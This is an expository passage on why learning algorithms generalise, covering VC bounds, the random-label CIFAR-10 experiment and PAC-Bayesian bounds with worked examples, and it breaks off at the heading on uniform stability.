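# PAC-Bayesian bounds and uniform stability as explanations of why learning algorithms generalise

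## What a generalisation bound says, and why it must look at the algorithm

A learning algorithm takes a finite set of examples and returns a predictor. The predictor generalises if it does about as well on new examples as on its training examples. A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how far its performance on new examples can differ from its performance on the training examples. Classical bounds, which go back to work by Vapnik and Chervonenkis around 1970, depend on how rich the set of available predictors is. PAC-Bayesian bounds and uniform stability depend on the algorithm that picks from that set. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a model of learning that Valiant proposed in 1984.) *Generalization Bounds* (Hellström, Durisi and colleagues, 2025) dates the first PAC-Bayesian results to 1997 and 1998, and the standard treatment of uniform stability to 2002.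 A third family of bounds, which became popular in 2016, uses mutual information, a quantity from communication theory.

### The learning problem

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, is a convenient running case. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each with one of ten labels, such as "cat" or "truck". An example $z$ is an image together with its label. The theory assumes that the $n$ training examples, which make up the sample $S$, are drawn independently from the same unknown distribution $D$, and that new examples also come from $D$.

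A loss $\ell(w,z)$, between 0 and $M$, scores the predictor $w$ on the example $z$. For classification the usual choice is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so that $M=1$ and an average loss is an error rate. Two averages matter:

$$R_S(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(w,z_i),\qquad R(w)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\,\ell(w,z).$$

The empirical risk $R_S(w)$ is the average loss on the sample. The population risk $R(w)$ is the expected loss on a fresh example. Unlike the empirical risk, it cannot be computed, because $D$ is unknown. The generalisation gap is $R(w)-R_S(w)$. A bad predictor can still have a small gap. For example, a program that answers "cat" to everything is wrong about 90% of the time on both the sample and new images, so its gap is close to zero. The excess risk measures how good a predictor is, and it equals $R(w)$ minus the lowest population risk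 that any allowed predictor achieves.

We can estimate a network's error rate to within about a percentage point from the 10,000 test images, without a theorem. However, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that held-out data provide a measurement after the fact and little insight into why an algorithm generalises. A good bound would predict how algorithms behave under a wide range of conditions.

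The gap is random because the training sample is random, and a theorem can bound it in two ways. A high-probability bound holds for all but a fraction $\delta$ of training samples, while an in-expectation bound limits only the average gap over samples. For example, the average gap is one percentage point if 99 samples out of 100 have no gap and the other has a gap of 100 points. A high-probability bound is therefore more useful to someone with a single training set, but an in-expectation bound is often easier to prove.

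### From one predictor to a whole class

Start with a predictor $w$ that somebody fixed before looking at the sample. Its $n$ losses are independent numbers between 0 and $M$ with mean $R(w)$, so $R_S(w)$ is an ordinary sample average. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, derives the resulting bound in a few lines, and they are worth following because PAC-Bayesian proofs reuse them. Hoeffding's inequality controls an exponential of the gap. For any $t>0$,

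$$\mathbb{E}_S\, e^{tn[R(w)-R_S(w)]}\le e^{nt^2M^2/8}.$$

Markov's inequality (a non-negative random quantity exceeds $a$ with probability at most its mean divided by $a$) turns this into a statement about probabilities: the gap exceeds $s$ with probability at most $e^{nt^2M^2/8-nts}$. The choice $t=4s/M^2$ makes that smallest, at $e^{-2ns^2/M^2}$. Set this equal to $\delta$, solve for $s$, and with probability at least $1-\delta$

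$$R(w)\le R_S(w)+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 50,000 images and $\delta=0.05$, the last term is 0.55 percentage points. It does not depend on the size of the predictor, so a network with a million weights gets the same guarantee as a one-line rule, provided that nobody used the sample to choose either one.

That proviso matters because each fixed predictor has its own 5% of unlucky samples, on which it looks better than it is. If the unlucky samples of a hundred predictors are independent of one another, then on 99.4% of samples at least one predictor looks better than it is, and an algorithm that minimises empirical risk will tend to pick it.

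The classical repair is to prove the bound for every predictor at once. If there are $K$ of them, the chance that any fails is at most the sum of their separate chances (the union bound), so it is enough to allow each a failure probability of $\delta/K$:

$$R(w)\le R_S(w)+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}}\quad\text{for all } w \text{ in the class.}$$

The inequality holds for whichever predictor the algorithm returns. Its last term depends on the number of predictors only through the logarithm, so a million predictors raise it only to 1.3 percentage points. But a neural network that stores 1,649,402 weights at 32 bits each has about $2^{52.8\text{ million}}$ possible settings, and the bound on its error rate is above 1,900%. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, because we know without any data that the error rate is at most 100%. For the bound to fall below 100% with these 50,000 images, the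 class could contain at most about $2^{144{,}000}$ predictors, or less than a tenth of a bit per weight.

Counting is also wasteful. Van Erven's *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (2014) makes the point that the union bound is crude when many predictors have very similar losses, and that the proof breaks down completely for a continuous class. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, deals with both problems for two-class labels by counting only the different labellings that a class can produce. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling them, some predictor in the class gets all the labels right. The VC dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For straight lines in the plane $d=3$, as Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues (2018), in *Generalization Error in Deep Learning*, illustrate: a line can separate three points (not in a row) in every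 possible way, but no four points allow this. Beyond $d$ points, the number of labellings grows only polynomially with the number of points, where it would otherwise double with each one. The union bound then has something finite to count, and with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$|R(w)-R_S(w)|\le\sqrt{\frac{C\,(d+\ln(1/\delta))}{n}}\quad\text{for all } w \text{ in the class,}$$

where $C$ is a constant. A class has the uniform convergence property if, for every distribution, a large enough sample brings all its gaps below any chosen level together. For two-class problems this happens exactly when $d$ is finite, and Hellström and colleagues give upper and lower limits on the sample size needed that differ only by a constant factor. So the theory is about as sharp as a worst-case theory can be.

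A class with few parameters can have a large VC dimension. The sine curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ have a single parameter and infinite VC dimension, an old example that Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, use to show that a short description does not make a class simple. For neural networks, though, the VC dimension does grow with the number of parameters. According to *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017), networks with $W$ weights in $k$ layers have a VC dimension of order $Wk\log W$, except when the number of layers is close to the number of weights. Image networks usually have more weights than training examples, so the VC dimension $d$ exceeds the number of examples $n$ and the bound is vacuous.

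### The random-label experiment

A vacuous bound might only mean that the proof was careless. In 2016 an experiment closed off that hope for the simplest kind of bound. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard networks on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once after replacing every label with a random one. They kept the architecture, the optimiser and its settings the same. With random labels there is nothing to learn, and they had expected training to stall or at least slow down a lot. It took longer only by a small constant factor. These are their accuracies without data augmentation or weight decay, two common aids to generalisation:

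| Network | Weights | True labels: training / test | Random labels: training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100.0% / 85.75% | 100.0% / 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100.0% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0% / 52.39% | 100.0% / 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0% / 50.51% | 99.34% / 10.61% |

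On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network trained on random labels reached 95.20% accuracy on the training set and 0.11% on the test set. The team also proved that a two-layer network with $2n+p$ weights can fit any labelling of $n$ points in $p$ dimensions. For their cropped CIFAR-10 images, that is roughly 102,000 weights, less than a tenth of the number in any network in the table.

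Uniform convergence gives a single bound on the generalisation gap that must hold for every predictor in the class and every distribution, including CIFAR-10 images with random labels. On that distribution, every predictor has a population risk of 90%, while the trained network in the Inception row has an empirical risk of zero, so the bound must be at least 90 percentage points. The theorem gives no smaller bound for the true labels, where the measured gap is about 14 points. A sharper proof would not help, because none of the bound's inputs differ between the two cases.

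Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why it does not help to restrict the class to the predictors that training can reach, in the hope that these form a small and well-behaved part of it. The same training procedure reached the networks that fit random labels, so the smaller class contains them too. The experiment is less of a problem for bounds that depend on the particular predictor that training produces, for example through the size of its weights or the margin by which it gets its answers right.

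Gastpar and colleagues consider any estimate of population risk computed from the class, the sample and the learned predictor. They show that if $n\le d/2$, the estimate must be off by about 1/8 or more for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution. They concede that it is debatable which published bounds the theorem covers. To illustrate what such estimates miss, they describe an algorithm that ignores the data and always returns the same network. The class is as rich as before, but anyone who knows how the algorithm works can use the bound for one fixed predictor and get 0.55 points. The sample and the network alone are not enough to justify using that bound.

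The same paper also proves that if an algorithm learns well enough on a sufficiently rich class, no bound for it can be tight for all distributions. A tight bound for such an algorithm therefore requires some assumption about the data as well as knowledge of the algorithm.

### Three ways to use the algorithm

PAC-Bayesian bounds measure how far the algorithm's output lies from a prior, a distribution over predictors fixed before seeing the data. Uniform stability measures how much the loss on any example can change when one training example changes. Information-theoretic bounds measure how much the output reveals about the training sample, an idea that *A unified framework for information-theoretic generalization bounds* (2023) traces back to PAC-Bayesian work.

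Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021) put uniform convergence, uniform stability and PAC-Bayesian bounds in a common form, in which the permitted gap depends on $n$, $\delta$ and one other thing. This is the class for uniform convergence, the algorithm for stability, and the algorithm's output distribution for PAC-Bayes. Zhang and colleagues concluded that their random-label experiment rules out uniform stability, among other explanations, because the definition of stability takes the worst case over all training samples, labels included, and so gives the same value for true and random labels.

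### Losses, gradient descent and randomised predictors

Stability arguments depend on the shape of the loss as a function of the parameters $w$. A toy problem illustrates the terms. A learner guesses a number $w$ between 0 and 1, the true number $z$ is also between 0 and 1, and the loss is either $|w-z|$ or $\tfrac12(w-z)^2$.

- A loss is $L$-Lipschitz if moving $w$ by a distance $r$ changes the loss by at most $Lr$. Both toy losses have $L=1$.
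- It is convex if its graph never dips below any of its tangents, so that $\ell(u)\ge\ell(v)+\langle\nabla\ell(v),u-v\rangle$. Both toy losses are convex.
- It is $\mu$-strongly convex if it rises above each tangent by at least $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|u-v\|^2$. The squared loss has $\mu=1$. The absolute loss has straight sides and is not strongly convex for any $\mu>0$.
- It is $\beta$-smooth if moving $w$ by $r$ changes the gradient by at most $\beta r$. The squared loss has $\beta=1$. The absolute loss is not smooth, because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at $w=z$.

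Adding a penalty $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|w\|^2$ to a convex loss makes it $\mu$-strongly convex, so $\mu$ also denotes the regulariser's strength. The 0–1 loss is a step function of a network's outputs, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists and cannot guide training. Practitioners therefore train on a smoother substitute, but for a deep network even that is not convex in the weights.

Gradient descent lowers the empirical risk by repeating the step $w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\nabla R_S(w_t)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. In the toy problem with squared loss, each step moves $w$ a fraction $\eta$ of the way to the sample mean. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one randomly chosen example at a time, $w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\nabla\ell(w_t,z_{i_t})$, for $T$ steps. With $\eta=0.1$, the example $z=1$ moves $w$ from $0.5$ to $0.55$. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) allows the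 examples to be chosen either by an independent random pick at every step or by repeated passes through the sample in a random order.

The PAC-Bayesian approach needs two more definitions. A randomised predictor is a probability distribution $Q$ over predictors, from which the user draws one at random to make a prediction. Its risk is the average risk under $Q$, so a fair coin toss between classifiers with error rates of 10% and 20% has a risk of 15%. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $Q$ is from another distribution $P$:

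$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_w Q(w)\ln\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)},$$

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous classes. It is zero only when the two distributions are equal. If $P$ is uniform over $K$ predictors and $Q$ is uniform over half of them, the divergence is $\ln 2$. If $Q$ puts everything on a single predictor, it is $\ln K$, exactly the term that the union bound charged for the whole class. And if $Q$ puts weight where $P$ has none, the divergence is infinite. That last case comes up at once with neural networks, because a continuous prior over weights gives any single trained network probability zero.

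## How PAC-Bayesian bounds work

The bound for one fixed predictor fails for a trained one because the trained predictor was chosen using the sample. Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, explains that the empirical risk of such a predictor is no longer an average of independent terms. PAC-Bayesian bounds address this with two distributions over predictors. The statistician fixes a prior $P$ before seeing the data. The algorithm uses the data to produce a posterior $Q$, and the bound grows with $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, which measures how far $Q$ is from $P$. Despite the names, neither distribution has to come from Bayes' rule. Alquier presents the result as a generalised union bound, in which the KL divergence replaces the logarithm of the number of predictors.

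Below, $R(Q)$ and $R_S(Q)$ stand for the population risk and the empirical risk averaged over predictors drawn from $Q$.

### The theorem and its proof

The version with the shortest proof is Catoni's. Fix a prior $P$, a number $\lambda>0$ and a failure probability $\delta$. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample, every posterior $Q$ satisfies

$$R(Q)\le R_S(Q)+\frac{\lambda M^2}{8n}+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}.$$

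The proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed predictor $w$, with $t=\lambda/n$. Alquier averages both sides over predictors drawn from the prior and then exchanges the two averages:

$$\mathbb{E}_S\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\,e^{\lambda[R(w)-R_S(w)]}\le e^{\lambda^2M^2/8n}.$$

This step of the proof needs the prior to be independent of the data. Hoeffding's inequality holds for each $w$ chosen without looking at $S$, and the exchange is valid only if $P$ is the same distribution for every sample. Without that condition the theorem would be false. If we could choose the prior after training, we could put all of it on the network that fitted random labels on CIFAR-10. The divergence would then be zero, and the bound on the network's error rate would be about 0.55%, although its true error rate is 90%.

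Markov's inequality turns the average over samples into a statement about nearly all of them. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\,e^{\lambda[R(w)-R_S(w)]}\le \frac{1}{\delta}\,e^{\lambda^2M^2/8n}.$$

So far $Q$ has not appeared. It enters through a change of measure, an inequality that Kullback knew for finite classes and that Donsker and Varadhan proved in general. For any bounded function $h$ of the predictor and any $Q$,

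$$\ln \mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\,e^{h(w)}\;\ge\;\ln\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\!\left[\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}\,e^{h(w)}\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\,h(w)-\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P).$$

The first step drops any predictors to which $Q$ gives no weight. The second is Jensen's inequality, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Now put $h(w)=\lambda[R(w)-R_S(w)]$, take logarithms in the Markov step, and combine the two:

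$$\lambda\,[R(Q)-R_S(Q)]-\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\frac{\lambda^2M^2}{8n}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

Dividing by $\lambda$ gives the theorem.

The change of measure holds for any two distributions and involves no probability over samples, so the single event from the Markov step covers every posterior at once. An algorithm can therefore try any number of posteriors on the same data and keep the one with the lowest bound, and that bound still holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Alquier also derives a bound in expectation by applying Jensen's inequality to the average over samples instead of Markov's inequality, which removes the term $\ln(1/\delta)$.

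### What the theorem assumes about the learner

As in the fixed-predictor bound, the examples must be independent and the loss must lie between 0 and $M$. The only other requirements are that the learner returns a distribution over predictors and that the prior is fixed in advance. (Part of the sample may shape the prior if the bound then uses only the rest.) The proof does not require the loss to be convex or smooth, training to converge, or the result to be insensitive to any one example. The algorithm affects the bound only through $R_S(Q)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, so two algorithms that reach the same $Q$ get the same bound, even if one used gradient descent and the other guessed.

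Someone who knows the algorithm well can still use that knowledge by choosing a prior that favours the predictors the algorithm tends to output. For the algorithm that ignores its data, a prior concentrated on its only output makes the divergence zero and recovers the fixed-predictor bound.

The parameter $\lambda$ needs some care, because it too must be fixed before seeing the data. For a given $Q$ the best value is $\lambda=\sqrt{8n[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)]}/M$, which would give

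$$R(Q)\le R_S(Q)+M\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

but this value depends on $Q$ and so on the sample. The usual way out is to prove the bound for a finite grid of values and pay for the choice with a union bound, which adds the logarithm of the size of the grid to the numerator. With $n=50{,}000$, a grid of all the whole numbers up to $n$ costs 10.8. A grid of powers of $e$ has only 11 values and costs 2.4, at the price of a slightly worse $\lambda$. Either is negligible next to a divergence in the thousands.

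### Short descriptions and noisy weights

When $Q$ puts everything on one predictor $w$, the divergence is $\ln(1/P(w))$. A prior is then much the same thing as a code. Suppose that we fix in advance a binary code for predictors in which no codeword is the beginning of another, and that $w$ has a codeword of $k$ bits. The weights $2^{-k}$ add up to at most one over all codewords, so they can serve as a prior, and the divergence is $k\ln 2$. For single predictors we do not even need a grid for $\lambda$. It is enough to go back to the union bound and allow each predictor a failure probability of $\delta\,2^{-k}$ in place of an equal share, which gives

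$$R(w)\le R_S(w)+M\sqrt{\frac{k\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\quad\text{for all } w \text{ with a codeword.}$$

This is the code-length bound, or Occam bound. With $n=60{,}000$ examples and $\delta=0.05$, a predictor with a 500-bit description has a penalty of 0.054, and one with an 8,000-bit description has a penalty of 0.215. The penalty reaches 1 at about 173,000 bits. We must choose the code before seeing the data, since otherwise we could give the trained network a one-bit description.

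With a continuous prior, under which any single network has infinite divergence, the usual remedy is to add noise. Let $P$ be a Gaussian centred at zero with standard deviation $\sigma$ for each of $W$ weights, and let $Q$ be a Gaussian centred at the trained weights $m$ with standard deviation $s$. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\frac{\|m\|^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{W}{2}\left[\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}-1+\ln\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}\right].$$

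The first term grows with the distance that training has moved the weights, and the second with the precision with which $Q$ specifies them. For the Inception network with 1,649,402 weights and 50,000 images, the second term alone adds a penalty of 546 percentage points when the noise is a tenth as wide as the prior, and 41 when it is nine tenths as wide. The bound is therefore useful only if the empirical risk stays low under noise almost as wide as the prior. Alquier connects this with flat minima, regions of weight space in which the empirical risk hardly changes, and notes that SGD tends to end up in them.

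### The Gibbs posterior

Catoni's bound holds for every $Q$, so we may ask which $Q$ makes it smallest. Only two of its terms involve $Q$, and the task is to minimise $R_S(Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)/\lambda$. Define

$$Q_\lambda(w)=\frac{P(w)\,e^{-\lambda R_S(w)}}{\mathbb{E}_{v\sim P}\,e^{-\lambda R_S(v)}}.$$

Writing out the divergence between $Q$ and $Q_\lambda$ from its definition gives the identity

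$$\lambda R_S(Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q_\lambda)-\ln\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\,e^{-\lambda R_S(w)}.$$

The last term does not depend on $Q$, and the divergence on the right is zero exactly when $Q=Q_\lambda$. So $Q_\lambda$, the Gibbs posterior, is the unique minimiser. It is the prior reweighted so that predictors with lower empirical risk get exponentially more mass. At $\lambda=0$ it is the prior, and as $\lambda$ grows it concentrates on the predictors with the lowest empirical risk. If the loss is the negative logarithm of a likelihood, then $\lambda=n$ gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior. However, such losses are often unbounded, and then the theorem above does not cover them. The name comes from statistical mechanics, where the same formula describes a system of particles at temperature $1/\lambda$.

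For this posterior the bound becomes

$$R(Q_\lambda)\le-\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\,e^{-\lambda R_S(w)}+\frac{\lambda M^2}{8n}+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda},$$

and it is small only if the prior already gives enough mass to predictors with low empirical risk.

Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?*, work through a case with only two predictors and 500 examples. One predictor makes no mistakes on the sample and the other is wrong half the time. The prior gives each a weight of one half, and $\delta=0.05$. They write Catoni's parameter as a temperature and set it to 0.01, which is $\lambda=100$ here. The Gibbs posterior then puts all but about $2\times10^{-22}$ of its mass on the better predictor. Its bound is 0.062, the sum of 0.007 for choosing between the two predictors, 0.030 for $\delta$ and 0.025 from Hoeffding's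 inequality. The average empirical risk under the prior is 0.25, so the guarantee for the posterior is much better than any we could give for the prior.

They contrast this with a more naive way to extend a guarantee from one predictor to others. If the loss is $L$-Lipschitz, moving from a fixed predictor $w_0$ to another at distance $r$ changes the generalisation gap by at most $2Lr$. But the move can lower the empirical risk by at most $Lr$, so the guarantee can never improve on the one for $w_0$. A prior that spreads its mass over many predictors is not subject to this limit. The prior's average risk does not determine the bound. A prior concentrated on one predictor with an empirical risk of 0.1 has a better average than 0.25, yet it leads to a bound of 0.155.

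The Gibbs posterior depends on $\lambda$, so a poor choice of $\lambda$ leads to poor predictions as well as a looser bound. If we use the theorem to assess a predictor that some other algorithm found, a poor $\lambda$ only loosens the bound. Alquier warns that when the bound is loose, the $\lambda$ that minimises it is unlikely to perform well in practice.

The same argument bounds excess risk. Averaged over samples, the population risk of the Gibbs posterior is at most the smallest value over all $Q$ of $R(Q)+\lambda M^2/8n+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)/\lambda$, where $R(Q)$ is also a population risk. For a uniform prior over $K$ predictors and the best $\lambda$, the average excess risk is at most $M\sqrt{\ln K/2n}$.

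### McAllester, Seeger–Maurer and Catoni

Hoeffding's inequality treats every loss as if it varied as much as a fair coin. A predictor with an error rate of 1% has far less variable losses, and its empirical risk is correspondingly more reliable. To exploit this, keep the three steps of the proof but replace the difference $R-R_S$ by another measure of discrepancy. For losses between 0 and 1, the natural choice is the KL divergence between two biased coins,

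$$\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)=(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}+q\ln\frac qp,$$

where $q$ and $p$ are the two coins' probabilities of landing heads.

The result is the Seeger–Maurer bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $Q$,

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(R_S(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}.$$

The bound on the population risk is the largest $R(Q)$ that satisfies the inequality, which can be found numerically. If $B$ is the right-hand side, a simpler but looser version is $R(Q)\le R_S(Q)+\sqrt{2R_S(Q)B}+2B$. The middle term vanishes when the empirical risk is zero, and the gap then shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ rather than $1/\sqrt n$. This matters for neural networks, which often fit their training data perfectly. The inequality also tightens the code-length bound. If the predictors with 500-bit and 8,000-bit descriptions make no mistakes on their 60,000 examples, their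 penalties fall from 0.054 to 0.006 and from 0.215 to 0.088, respectively.

McAllester's bound is older, and one can recover it, with better constants than in 1999, from Pinsker's inequality $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)\ge2(q-p)^2$:

$$R(Q)\le R_S(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

It is never tighter than the Seeger–Maurer bound, but it is easier to read and has no $\lambda$ to choose. Catoni's monograph of 2007 contains a sharper relative of the bound proved above, again for losses between 0 and 1:

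$$R(Q)\le\frac{1-\exp\!\big(-[\lambda R_S(Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)]/n\big)}{1-e^{-\lambda/n}}.$$

The table compares them on the two-predictor example. It gives the bound on the population risk when $Q$ puts all its probability on the better predictor, so that $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\ln2$, for empirical risks of 0% and 30%.

| Bound ($n=500$, $\delta=0.05$) | Empirical risk 0% | Empirical risk 30% |
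|---|---|---|
| Catoni, simple form, $\lambda=100$ | 6.2% | 36.2% |
| McAllester | 8.7% | 38.7% |
| Seeger–Maurer | 1.5% | 38.3% |
| Catoni (2007), $\lambda=100$ | 4.1% | 35.9% |
| Catoni (2007), $\lambda=1{,}000$ | 0.9% | 52.6% |

At zero empirical risk the Seeger–Maurer bound is about six times smaller than McAllester's, and at 30% the two are nearly equal. Catoni's bounds are the smallest in both columns, but each column needs a different $\lambda$, and the wrong one makes the bound much looser. They are smaller because they lack the term $\ln(2\sqrt n)$, which here is 3.8, slightly more than the sum of the divergence and $\ln(1/\delta)$. If the divergence were in the thousands, this term would hardly matter.

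Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) explain this pattern in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*. They study a generic theorem by Germain and others that allows any convex measure of discrepancy and includes the Seeger–Maurer and Catoni (2007) bounds as special cases. For a given sample, no choice of discrepancy beats Catoni's bound with the best $\lambda$, which equals the Seeger–Maurer bound without $\ln(2\sqrt n)$. Because $\lambda$ must be chosen before seeing the sample, this value is a limit on the proof technique, not a proven bound. They also found a case in which samples vary so much that the Seeger–Maurer bound is tighter on average than Catoni's with any single $\lambda$. They left open whether $\ln(2\sqrt n)$ can be removed entirely, a question Langford had raised in 2002.

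The Seeger–Maurer bound also implies that fitting random labels requires a large divergence. Suppose that $Q$ fits the randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images perfectly, while its population risk is 90%. Then the left-hand side is $\mathrm{kl}(0\|0.9)=\ln10$, and for at least 95% of samples the divergence must be at least $50{,}000\ln10-9$, or about 115,000 nats (166,000 bits). This is almost exactly the information in 50,000 random labels with ten equally likely values, and the limit holds for any prior and any network. With true labels, the divergence need not be so large. A PAC-Bayesian bound can therefore differ between true and random labels, which the VC bound cannot. This does not settle whether anyone can find a prior that makes the PAC-Bayesian bound small for the true labels.

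### Returning to a single predictor

The theorem covers a network that draws fresh random weights for each prediction, but most users train and deploy one network. Replacing the random predictor with a single one is called derandomisation, and how much this weakens the guarantee depends on the loss function.

If the loss is convex in the weights, a bound on $R(Q)$ also holds for the single predictor with the average weights $\bar w=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\,w$, because Jensen's inequality puts its risk at or below $R(Q)$. The same argument covers an average of the predictions if the loss is convex in the prediction. For the 0–1 loss, the predictors can vote, weighted by $Q$. The vote is wrong only where at least half the mass of $Q$ is wrong, so its error rate is at most $2R(Q)$. The error rate is usually much lower than that, and bounds that also use the variance of the errors close part of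 the gap. A deep network's loss is not convex in its weights, so the guarantee for average weights does not apply, and voting requires keeping many networks.

One alternative uses margins. The margin of an example is the network's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, set out the standard argument. Let $Q$ be the trained weights $w$ plus random noise, and suppose that with probability at least one half the noise changes every score on every possible input by less than $\gamma/4$. Under such noise no margin moves by as much as $\gamma/2$. An example that the trained network gets wrong therefore has a margin below $\gamma/2$ in the noisy network, and a training example with a margin of at most $\gamma/2$ in the noisy network has one below $\gamma$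 in the trained network. Chaining these facts with a PAC-Bayesian bound for the noisy network gives

$$R(w)\le R_{S,\gamma}(w)+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(6n/\delta)}{n-1}},$$

where $R_{S,\gamma}(w)$ is the fraction of training examples with a margin of at most $\gamma$.

The resulting bound is weaker in several ways. Correct but unconfident answers now count as mistakes, and the factor in front of $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/n}$ is more than five times as large as in McAllester's bound. The most serious problem is that the noise must be harmless on every possible input, so it must be small, and small noise means a large divergence. The usual way to ensure that the noise is harmless multiplies together the spectral norms of the layers (the most that each layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector). If each of ten layers can double a vector's length, the penalty includes a factor of 1,024.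 Yi and colleagues tighten the bound by allowing more noise in the weights to which the outputs are less sensitive.

Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, replace margins by smoothness. They start from an exact accounting. To turn a bound on $R(Q)$ into one on the risk of the average weights, one must add

$$\big[R(\bar w)-R(Q)\big]-\big[R_S(\bar w)-R_S(Q)\big].$$

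Removing the noise changes both the population risk and the empirical risk, and the remainder is the difference between these changes. For Gaussian noise and smooth losses, they show that this remainder shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, with a factor that is smaller when the network's outputs have small first and second derivatives with respect to the weights. By contrast, some margin arguments leave a remainder that does not shrink with $n$. However, the smooth-loss result does not apply directly to the 0–1 loss, which is not smooth.

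A third option is to draw one predictor from $Q$ and keep it. In the proof, skip the change of measure, rewrite the average over $P$ as an average over $Q$, and apply Markov's inequality to the sample and the draw together. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over both,

$$R(w)\le R_S(w)+\frac{\lambda M^2}{8n}+\frac{\ln\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}.$$

This bound requires no assumptions about margins or smoothness, but it holds only for the posterior that a rule fixed in advance computes from the sample, not for all posteriors at once. It also covers only a noisy copy of the trained network. The log-ratio varies from draw to draw, and Viallard and colleagues found that this makes the bound hard to use as a training objective. They replace the log-ratio with the Rényi divergence, which is related to the KL divergence and does not depend on the draw. In theory their bound should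 be looser, but it led to better results in their experiments. Apart from the larger divergence, it is looser mainly because of a term of about 0.002 in the Seeger–Maurer inequality when $n=5{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$.

### Small samples and test sets

Someone who only wants a guarantee on a predictor's error can hold back some examples from training and apply a bound for fixed predictors to them. With 10,000 images to spare, it is hard to get a tighter guarantee any other way. A PAC-Bayesian bound can use every example for both training and the guarantee, so it should have its best chance of doing better when there are only 30 examples in total and holding some back would harm training.

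Foong and colleagues tested this on artificial problems with two classes and one-dimensional inputs. To find out how tight each bound could be in principle, they used 80,000 practice problems to train neural networks. They trained some to turn a data set into a prior and a posterior with the smallest possible bound, and others to do well on held-out examples. They then averaged each bound over 1,024 new problems, with $\delta=0.1$.

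The test-set method has two versions. The exact version uses the binomial distribution to calculate how high the error rate could be, given the number of mistakes on the held-out examples. The Chernoff bound is a simpler approximation, equivalent to the Seeger–Maurer bound with $Q=P$ and without the term $\ln(2\sqrt n)$. The differences are large at this scale. With one mistake on 18 held-out examples, the upper bound on the error rate is 19.9% by the exact method, 24.4% by the Chernoff bound, and 34.7% by the Seeger–Maurer bound for a fixed predictor.

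With 30 examples, the best PAC-Bayesian bounds, Catoni's 2007 bound and one with a learned measure of discrepancy, were slightly tighter than the best Chernoff bounds. These two PAC-Bayesian bounds used a prior built from 12 of the examples. The Seeger–Maurer bound was the loosest PAC-Bayesian bound. The exact test-set method gave the tightest guarantee, using 12 examples for training and 18 for testing. The generic theorem cannot achieve all of this advantage, since at $Q=P$ it can at best match the Chernoff bound. But the test-set method's predictors had learned from only 12 examples, and their actual error rate was about twice that of the PAC-Bayesian predictors.

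## How uniform stability bounds work

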